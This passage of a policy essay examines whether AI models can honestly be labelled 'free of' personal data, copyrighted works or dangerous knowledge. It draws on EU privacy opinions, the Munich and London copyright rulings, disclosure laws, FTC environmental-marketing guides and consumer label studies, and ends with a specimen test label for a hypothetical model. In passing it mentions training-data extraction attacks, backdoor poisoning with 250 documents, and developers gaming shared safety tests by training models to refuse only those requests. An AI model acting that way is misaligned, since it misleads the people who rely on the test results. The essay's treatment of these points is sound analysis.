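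- that someone will obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The assessment must cover "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to extract the data. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* notes that these include membership inference and inversion attacks, which are attempts to reconstruct training data from a model.

The opinion does not put a number on "insignificant" or say whether to measure the likelihood per person, per query or in some other way. Suppose an attack recovers the home addresses of 50 people from a model trained on web pages about 100 million. That is only one person in two million, but the attack works on those 50 every time someone repeats it. A busy chatbot that reveals one private detail per million replies can still reveal many over time. A developer who wants to call a model anonymous should therefore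 report the likelihood per person and per query, and the success rate of each attack.

The developer, as the company responsible for the data, must "demonstrate with evidence" that the model meets the standard, according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Regulators can ask how the company chose and cleaned the training data, what it did to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises companies to set up a procedure for the assessment and document the likelihood of extraction. If the documents don't show that the measures worked, a regulator can find that the company has failed in its duty to account for its use of personal data, even if nobody has extracted any.

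This is stricter than any requirement the sellers in the last section had to meet before they advertised. But the attacks are a weak point. Membership inference rarely detects text that appeared only once in a large model's training data, so a model can resist it without being anonymous. A developer could check the attacks with a positive control, by training a copy of the model on records of invented people and counting how many the attacks recover.

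Hamburg's data protection authority took nearly the opposite view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a large language model stores no personal data, because text enters the model as fragments of words and the weights record only mathematical relationships among them. On this view, people can exercise their rights over what a chatbot writes about them, but not over the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model whose developer had broken privacy law in training it.

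The argument about fragments is not convincing for details that a model can reproduce. A compressed file doesn't hold readable sentences either, but everyone accepts that it contains the document. Hamburg's case is stronger for personal facts that no realistic attack can extract. The two positions are close there, since the EDPB would also call a model anonymous if extraction were unlikely enough. Under the EDPB's opinion, even an unlawfully trained model can fall outside the GDPR if it is anonymous by the time anyone uses it. In practice, the two differ because Hamburg presumes that a model is free of personal data, while the EDPB requires the developer to prove it.

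The definition of personal data has also changed somewhat since then. In September 2025, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and a banking agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data about people is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify them. Two months later, the Commission proposed writing a similar idea into the GDPR. If regulators applied this to AI models, the same weights could be personal data for a developer that still has the training set and anonymous for a customer that doesn't. But the ruling was not about AI, and it would not help a customer who can get a name and address out of a model with a simple prompt.

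### Copies of works: Munich and London

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London ruled a week apart on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. They reached different conclusions, partly because they had different evidence.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Its evidence was that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). OpenAI replied that its models hold statistical patterns learned from data, not specific texts, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*.

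The Munich court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics, and it treated this memorisation itself as copying, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The lyrics were too long and complex for the models' answers to match them by coincidence. The court found that both storing the lyrics in the weights and reproducing them in answers infringed copyright, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. It ordered OpenAI to stop both, give GEMA information and pay damages, but dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

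This is the extraction test that Zhang and colleagues consider sound evidence of training. GEMA extracted the nine songs, so they were in the model, but the ruling does not establish whether the model also contained songs that GEMA did not try or could not extract. Anyone repeating the test would have to switch off web search, because a chatbot with web search can find lyrics that aren't in its weights.

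In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, the legal scholar Wyczik objects that the court confused incidental memorisation with copying. Wyczik argues that the ruling stretches "reproduction" too far and undermines the EU's exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for automated analysis. This is a fair worry about how the ruling affects training in general, but it is less persuasive about these lyrics, which users could read on their screens.

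The ruling is not final, as OpenAI's appeal was pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich in September 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges referred to a Hungarian case, C-250/25, in which the EU's Court of Justice was expected to clarify some of the same questions.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that was trained on millions of Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the images users generated, after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The remaining part of its main copyright claim was that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

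The High Court rejected Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy on 4 November 2025. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some point contained a copy. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty won only a narrow part of its trade mark claim, over generated images with versions of its watermarks. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

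The London ruling does not prove that image generators are free of copies, because Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs. It argued that the weights infringed because making them had involved copying, so the court never had to weigh the kind of evidence that GEMA produced. Such evidence exists for Stable Diffusion. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 images that appeared most often in its training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption, and found about 100 near-copies. That is one in 3,500 of the images they tried, which they had picked as the most likely to be memorised.

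In both countries the copyright owner has to prove that the model contains a copy. If nobody can extract the work, the owner will probably lose, even if the model memorised it. Under the EDPB's opinion, the developer loses if its tests are equally inconclusive. A court could therefore treat a model as free of copies while a privacy regulator, given the same test results, refuses to treat it as free of personal data.

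This also gives developers a reason to block outputs. In the Munich case, a filter would have left the lyrics in the weights, and storing them would still have been unlawful under the court's reasoning, but GEMA would have had much more trouble proving that the weights contained them.

### What developers must disclose

Disclosure laws offer another way to find out what went into a model. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The Commission's template for the summary, from July 2025, sets the numerical cut-offs that the other laws lack:

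- for public datasets, a developer must name each one that makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public datasets it used for that type of data, such as text or images;
- for scraped websites, it must list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content it took;
- a small or medium-sized company may list the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 of them, whichever is fewer.

These cut-offs determine which sources a developer must list, and they leave a lot out. A developer that scraped a million domains has to list 100,000 of them, and a small company that scraped the same million has to list only 1,000. A developer that used ten trillion tokens of text from public datasets needn't name a dataset with 290 billion. The template asks for a general description of the smaller datasets. A novelist who can't find her website in the summary learns almost nothing about whether the model trained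 on it. The summary also would not reveal a contaminant like the 2,236 links that LAION removed.

The cut-offs suit the summary's purpose, which is to give copyright owners and others a general picture without forcing companies to publish everything. But they are based on size, and a single small website could hold all 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a behaviour.

California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including where they came from, roughly how many items they contain and whether the developer used synthetic data. The developer must also state whether the datasets include personal information, and whether they include copyrighted material or are entirely in the public domain. The law sets no minimum size for a dataset.

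A developer that answers "no" to the legally required question about personal information makes an absence claim with an implied cut-off of zero. This claim is more useful than a gap in the European list because a single counterexample would disprove it. But the California law does not require the developer to run a test, keep records for inspectors or let anyone see the data, and it sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued days before the law took effect, arguing that even these summaries would expose trade secrets.

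A disclosure could support an absence claim only if the developer stated that its list was complete and someone checked the list against the training run, using methods like those of Choi and colleagues. Neither law requires this. A developer that trained on the open web can hardly answer "no" to California's questions truthfully, so most truthful "no" answers will come from developers with small, well-documented datasets, whose answers are also the easiest to check.

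## How can a true label mislead, and what should a better one say?

A "free of" label can be accurate and still mislead buyers about a product. American regulators have dealt with this in advertising for clothes, paint and packaging. Section 260.9 of the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), or Green Guides, explains how the agency judges claims that a product is free of a substance. The 2012 text was still current in July 2026.

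Under section 260.9, a true claim may still deceive in either of two cases:

- the product contains or uses something else that poses the same or a similar environmental risk;
- nobody has associated the substance with that kind of product.

A seller may sometimes make the claim even though the product contains a trace of the substance, if it meets three conditions:

- the amount is no more than an acknowledged trace contaminant or background level;
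- the trace does not cause the material harm that consumers typically associate with the substance;
- nobody added the substance on purpose.

The Guides are not legally binding. To act against a seller, the agency must prove that the claim was unfair or deceptive under general advertising law. Sellers have found the section hard to apply. Georges (2024), writing in the trade press, called its statements potentially confusing and reported that an industry association had asked the agency for updated examples. The Guides cover only environmental marketing, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

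### Substitutes with a similar risk

The Federal Trade Commission gives the example of T-shirts labelled as made with a "chlorine-free bleaching process". The process releases less of the harmful by-products of chlorine bleaching, but still a significant amount. The claim is deceptive because buyers would think the process had none of the risks of chlorine bleaching. The seller could instead claim that the process releases 50 per cent less of the by-products, if it had evidence for the figure.

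BPA-free plastic is a more familiar case. BPA (bisphenol A), an ingredient of some hard plastics, can interfere with hormones, and some manufacturers replaced it with close chemical relatives such as bisphenol S. PolicyRisk, an unofficial summary of the Guides, gives "BPA-free" as an example of a deceptive claim if the substitute raises similar hormonal concerns. The agency's own section does not mention BPA, and whether a particular bottle breaks the rule depends on the evidence about its substitute.

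A label can also encourage substitution. Bauner and Lavoie of UMass Amherst studied yogurt, ice cream, bread and nut spreads launched in the United States between 2020 and 2023. They found that some front-of-package nutrition labels may lead manufacturers to replace sugar with other sweeteners. They also found that "natural" claims, in which they included "free-from" claims, were unreliable guides to nutrition.

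AI developers can make similar substitutions. Alembic's maker could replace a forbidden handbook with practice questions derived from it, or remove text about nerve agents but leave in text about other poisons that are as dangerous and easier to make. Maiwald and colleagues' narrow filters had this second weakness, since they mostly affected the virus families they removed. Each label would be true, but a buyer worried about copying or poisoning would be little better off.

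To apply the substitution rule to AI, someone has to decide which risks are similar. A buyer who cares about mass poisoning would group nerve agents with other poisons, while a company that only has to comply with a chemical weapons law might not. Alembic's maker can avoid this disagreement by naming the risk it tested for and listing the closest substitutes it did not test.

### Absences that mean nothing

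A seller can also advertise the absence of something nobody would expect to find. A maker of text-only chatbots could promise that they never generate intimate photographs. The developer of a tiny language model could boast that it can't help design a new virus, which is true of every model that size. Both claims would wrongly suggest that competitors have these problems.

This rule is harder to apply when buyers don't know what is normal. In 2019, Portuguese-speaking volunteers in a study of gluten-free labels rated how likely various foods were to contain gluten, and on average they leaned towards thinking that rice does. A gluten-free label on rice would have corrected that mistake. A school might want to know that a homework chatbot has no image generator. The label "This product cannot generate images" would give it that information without implying that the developer had removed something.

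### Traces of unwanted data

The Guides illustrate the trace rule with insulation labeled "formaldehyde free." The manufacturer doesn't use formaldehyde to bind the material, but the insulation still gives off traces of it. Formaldehyde is present in virtually all indoor air, and the insulation emits less than outdoor air typically contains. The seller can also show that these traces do no material harm. The label is therefore not deceptive.

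Alembic's training set would meet the background condition too easily. The filter reduced the number of documents giving steps for making nerve agents from about 200 per million in the original collection to about 10. But if "background" means the level on the open web, a developer that scraped the web and filtered nothing would also be at background level. The Federal Trade Commission admits in a footnote that "trace contaminant" and "background level" are imprecise terms and that each substance needs its own analysis. For AI, a more useful background would be the level that remains after a good current filter is applied.

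That makes the claim depend mostly on the harm condition, which a count of documents can't settle. Souly and colleagues taught models a hidden behaviour with only 250 documents, so a tiny residue isn't necessarily harmless. A data claim that allows traces therefore needs a capability test as well. Alembic's maker would have to show, for instance with the closed-book test, that the leftover documents had not given the model the capability buyers worry about.

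The condition about intent would rule out a "free of" claim for some AI products, however small the amount. Adobe chose to include AI-generated pictures in Firefly's training data, so it could not have called the ones from Midjourney accidental contamination. Web pages that slip past a filter are more like the formaldehyde in the insulation, because no one chose to include them.

The Guides allow no trace of the substance for some claims. An "ozone-friendly" label is deceptive if the product contains any ozone-depleting substance. The same rule should apply to a claim that a training set is free of known child sexual abuse images.

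The Guides also require a seller to make clear which part of a product a claim covers. If a plastic package containing a shower curtain is labelled only "recyclable", the claim is deceptive unless both the package and the curtain can be recycled, apart from minor parts. By analogy, an unqualified "free of nerve-agent knowledge" label on Alembic should be true of the weights, the chat product and the version with web search, but it is false of the version with search.

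### How shoppers read absence labels

In 2015 Priven and colleagues tested whether a "free" label improves people's opinion of food even if the missing ingredient doesn't exist. Participants saw two packages of crackers that were identical except that one had a "free" label, and chose the one they thought was healthier (Prada, Godinho and colleagues, 2019, *The impact of gluten-free claim on the perceived healthfulness*). One label was "MUI-free", and the researchers had made up MUI. Nearly 22 per cent of the Massachusetts shoppers they tested picked an MUI-free product because they thought it was healthier, compared with 25 per cent for "gluten-free".

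The small gap suggests that knowledge of gluten contributed little to the effect of the gluten-free label. But more than three-quarters of the shoppers did not pick the MUI-free product for that reason. The design may also have exaggerated the effect, because the label was the only difference between the packages and some people may have guessed the study's purpose.

To reduce that problem, Prada and colleagues showed each of their 202 volunteers only one version of each product. One group saw flour, bread, rice and rice crackers with a gluten-free symbol, and the other saw the same foods with a plain green circle. People rated the labelled foods as healthier, at 5.75 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.40. They also thought the labelled foods had fewer calories and were less processed, neither of which follows from the absence of gluten. Psychologists call this a halo effect. The differences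 were small, and the volunteers were mostly young people recruited through social networks.

EUFIC's *Free-from labels (2016-2017)* also reports that Europeans judged foods with free-from labels healthier overall, most strongly for "GMO-free" and "palm-oil-free". Song and Im found in 2017 that an "additive-free" claim improved the image of unhealthy foods more than that of healthy ones. If buyers of AI react similarly, the weakest products would benefit most from a label.

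The evidence is weaker when people taste, choose or pay for food:

- The Alligator, a student newspaper, reports an experiment in which 97 people at the University of Florida ate gluten-free biscuits and crisps, half with a "gluten-free" label and half with a "conventional" one. They saw no nutritional difference, although 37 per cent said in a survey afterwards that gluten-free products were healthier.
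- *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection* covers more than 400 participants. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the labels, but the labels did not change what they selected. The study was too small to detect small effects.
- Panidi, Grebenschikova and colleagues (2025), in *Opposing effects of sugar-free claims on perceived healthiness and sweetness*, had 50 people bid real money for sweets and baked goods. A "sugar-free" label made products seem healthier, which raised bids, but also less sweet and tasty, which lowered them. The overall effect was not significant.

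An AI label may have no such drawback to offset its halo effect, since a buyer has little reason to think that a model free of weapons knowledge will be worse at writing emails. But companies that buy AI systems can run their own trials, which food shoppers can't easily do. The food studies are therefore grounds for predicting that people would think better of an AI product with an absence label, but not for estimating how much better.

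Panidi and colleagues also asked 100 other people what "sugar-free" meant. Only 48 per cent shared the researchers' definition, that such products have no refined sugar but may contain natural sweeteners such as honey or stevia. Explaining a term can change what people want. In a 2018 survey by Syrengelas, people given no further information preferred meat with a "natural" label, but those who had read the official definitions did not. That is a good reason to put a definition on an AI label, as long as buyers will read it.

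### How people read labels on AI

Explicit warnings about an AI system seem to change people's opinion of it slightly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw no label, some a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, with or without a description of the effects.

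The basic AI notice made no measurable difference to how people saw the chatbot. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in it slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but people felt just as well understood. The warnings also had only a limited effect on how far people took its advice. Because a warning is not an absence label, these results don't show how buyers would react to "free of", but they do suggest that a company can't count on small print to undo the impression left by a large badge.

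Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) mostly liked the idea of labels for AI, and many wanted a "central" body to issue them. One distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting a label about a model's performance. Someone can reasonably believe that Alembic refused every test request and still not trust it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that users' trust is fragile if some labels are wrong, so one seller's careless claim could damage trust in honest sellers' labels too.

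### No "free" without a true zero

Many people who wrote to the FDA about gluten wanted "free" to mean none at all. By that standard, an AI company that can't prove complete absence should choose another word, and buyers would not need to learn how much the label allows.

A small developer could meet this standard for data if it trained only on a collection small enough to check in full. But most build on another company's model and can't vouch for its training data. No developer could meet it for capabilities or outputs, because no number of clean trials can prove that a model will never show a given capability or produce a given output.

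If regulators accepted a test that found no harmful replies as proof that a chatbot never gives them, they would reward companies for testing less. Suppose two chatbots each give a harmful reply to one request in 10,000. A company that tests its chatbot with 100 requests has a 99 per cent chance of finding nothing and keeping its label. A company that sends 30,000 has only a 5 per cent chance, so it would very likely lose the label even though its chatbot is no worse.

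### A published cut-off with a test

The FDA took this approach to most gluten-free food. Supporters of this approach accept that traces are unavoidable and want everyone to meet the same public limit. For AI, the test should compare the cut-off with the upper confidence bound on the failure rate, not with the number of failures found. A company with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 couldn't pass with only 100 failure-free trials, because the bound would still be about 3 per cent.

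Testing costs the same however many customers a developer has, so it burdens small developers most. If an expert needs two minutes to check each reply, 3,000 replies take 100 hours, and each new version may need another round. Someone also has to write 3,000 requests that differ in more than wording. A shared set of requests would lower the cost, but developers could then train their models to refuse just those requests. A longer test that allows one failure would reject fewer good products by chance, but it would cost even more.

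Companies would still have a reason to write easy requests or use a grader that misses harmful replies. A positive control can expose both problems if the company has to publish the result. A company that has passed gains nothing by testing further unless the label expires.

### Certifying the process

When no test of a finished product is good enough, regulators and certifiers can check how the company made it. The FDA does this for soy sauce, and Fairly Trained does it for licensed training data. This suits claims about training data particularly well, because outsiders can't tell from a finished model that a text was left out.

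The paperwork can be cheap, as it is for Fairly Trained's smallest applicants. Keeping thorough records costs more, but a small developer that starts early may find it easier than a large one that has to reconstruct years of data collection. A full audit of the training run would cost much more.

Certification encourages a company to keep good records, but not to find out whether its process worked. The certifier may not check carefully either, since applicants pay it and can choose another certifier. The Green Guides accept a reasonable fee, because consumers expect sellers to pay for certification. They are stricter about independence, and in one example a "Certified Non-Toxic" seal is deceptive because industry members can veto changes to the certifier's standards.

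A seller with a certificate still needs evidence for everything the certificate leads buyers to believe. The Guides also warn against environmental seals that don't state their basis, because consumers may take them to promise a general benefit. A "Certified Safe AI" logo would have the same fault. A label reading "Training data licensed, based on the company's written answers" would be much less impressive but more accurate.

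### Measurements without a badge

A developer can follow Currie's advice to chemists and publish its measurements: the number of trials, the number of failures and the upper bound on the failure rate, without a label or a pass/fail judgment. A hospital and a games company could then each decide what failure rate to accept.

Reporting an upper bound on the failure rate is the easiest approach for small developers. A developer that can run only 300 independent trials can honestly report a bound of 1 per cent if it finds no failures. If it finds one, it reports a slightly worse figure and does not lose a badge. Further testing is usually worthwhile even after failures, because it narrows the uncertainty.

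Few people may read the figures on a label. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* thought that "most people probably don't care" about properly understanding an AI system. A company can also publish only its best results. And a buyer who doesn't know the normal rate can't tell whether 0.1 per cent is good.

For outputs and capabilities, the best compromise is a label that gives the measurement in the headline and omits the word "free". Buyers or regulators who need a simple rule can set a cut-off for the upper bound. Claims about training data also need process records. Requiring developers to remove every known illegal image makes sense, but they should describe the result as "no known matches" on a given date.

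### A specimen label

Suppose that Alembic's maker repeats its output test with 3,000 separately written requests and finds no reply that gives steps for making a nerve agent. It could publish this label:

| Alembic 2.1 | Steps for making nerve agents: none found in 3,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Result | 0 harmful replies in 3,000 independent trials |
| Upper bound | 0.1 per cent of requests, at 95 per cent confidence |
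| Positive control | The grader caught 194 of 200 harmful replies from a version of Alembic with unfiltered training data and no refusals |
| Scope | Single requests in English to the chat product, with web search off |
| Not tested | Long conversations, other poisons, copies that users have fine-tuned |
| Tested | October 2026 |
| Expires | After any further training, new tool, or change to the filters or standing instructions, and on 30 April 2027 at the latest |

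The grader missed 3 per cent of the harmful replies in the positive control, so the company has to divide the bound by 0.97. This raises it from 0.0998 to 0.103 per cent, which still rounds to 0.1 but is slightly too high to support a promise of fewer than 1 harmful reply in 1,000. To make that promise, the company would need about 3,100 clean trials, and slightly more to allow for uncertainty about the grader's miss rate.

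A reader may infer that Alembic 2.1 probably gives such steps in response to at most about 1 in 1,000 requests like those in the test, and that the grader would have recognised most harmful replies. The true rate could be far lower, even zero. But if it were 1 in 1,000, a customer who sent 1,000 such requests would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

The label doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because a model that has the knowledge but has learned to refuse would produce the same result. It doesn't cover someone who keeps rephrasing a request over a long conversation, or a version with web search. It isn't evidence that Alembic is accurate, protects privacy or refuses to help with other poisons.

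Comparing two such labels can also mislead. If a competitor tested its chatbot 600 times without a failure, its upper bound would be 0.5 per cent, five times Alembic's. The competitor's product might be just as safe, because the difference between the bounds comes entirely from the number of trials. A small developer with no label may not have been able to afford the test.

The expiry line has a parallel in the Green Guides, under which a company that cut its packaging years ago and still advertises "less waste than the leading national brand" should have evidence that the comparison remains accurate. AI products change faster than packaging, so Alembic's label expires when the product changes in any way that could affect the result. Its fixed end date covers changes outside the product, such as users finding better ways to get around the refusals.

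The Guides also require a seller to put important qualifications close to the claim, in plain language and large enough type. "Web search off" therefore has to be on the label. The full list of request types and the details of the positive control can go on a web page, because leaving them off the label doesn't mislead a buyer.

Alembic's maker should test how buyers read the label before using it. Following Prada and colleagues, it could show one group of buyers the specimen label, another a "nerve-agent-free" badge and a third no label. If the group with the badge also rated Alembic as more accurate or more private, the badge would have a halo effect. The company could then ask each group whether the label still applies once a customer turns on web search.
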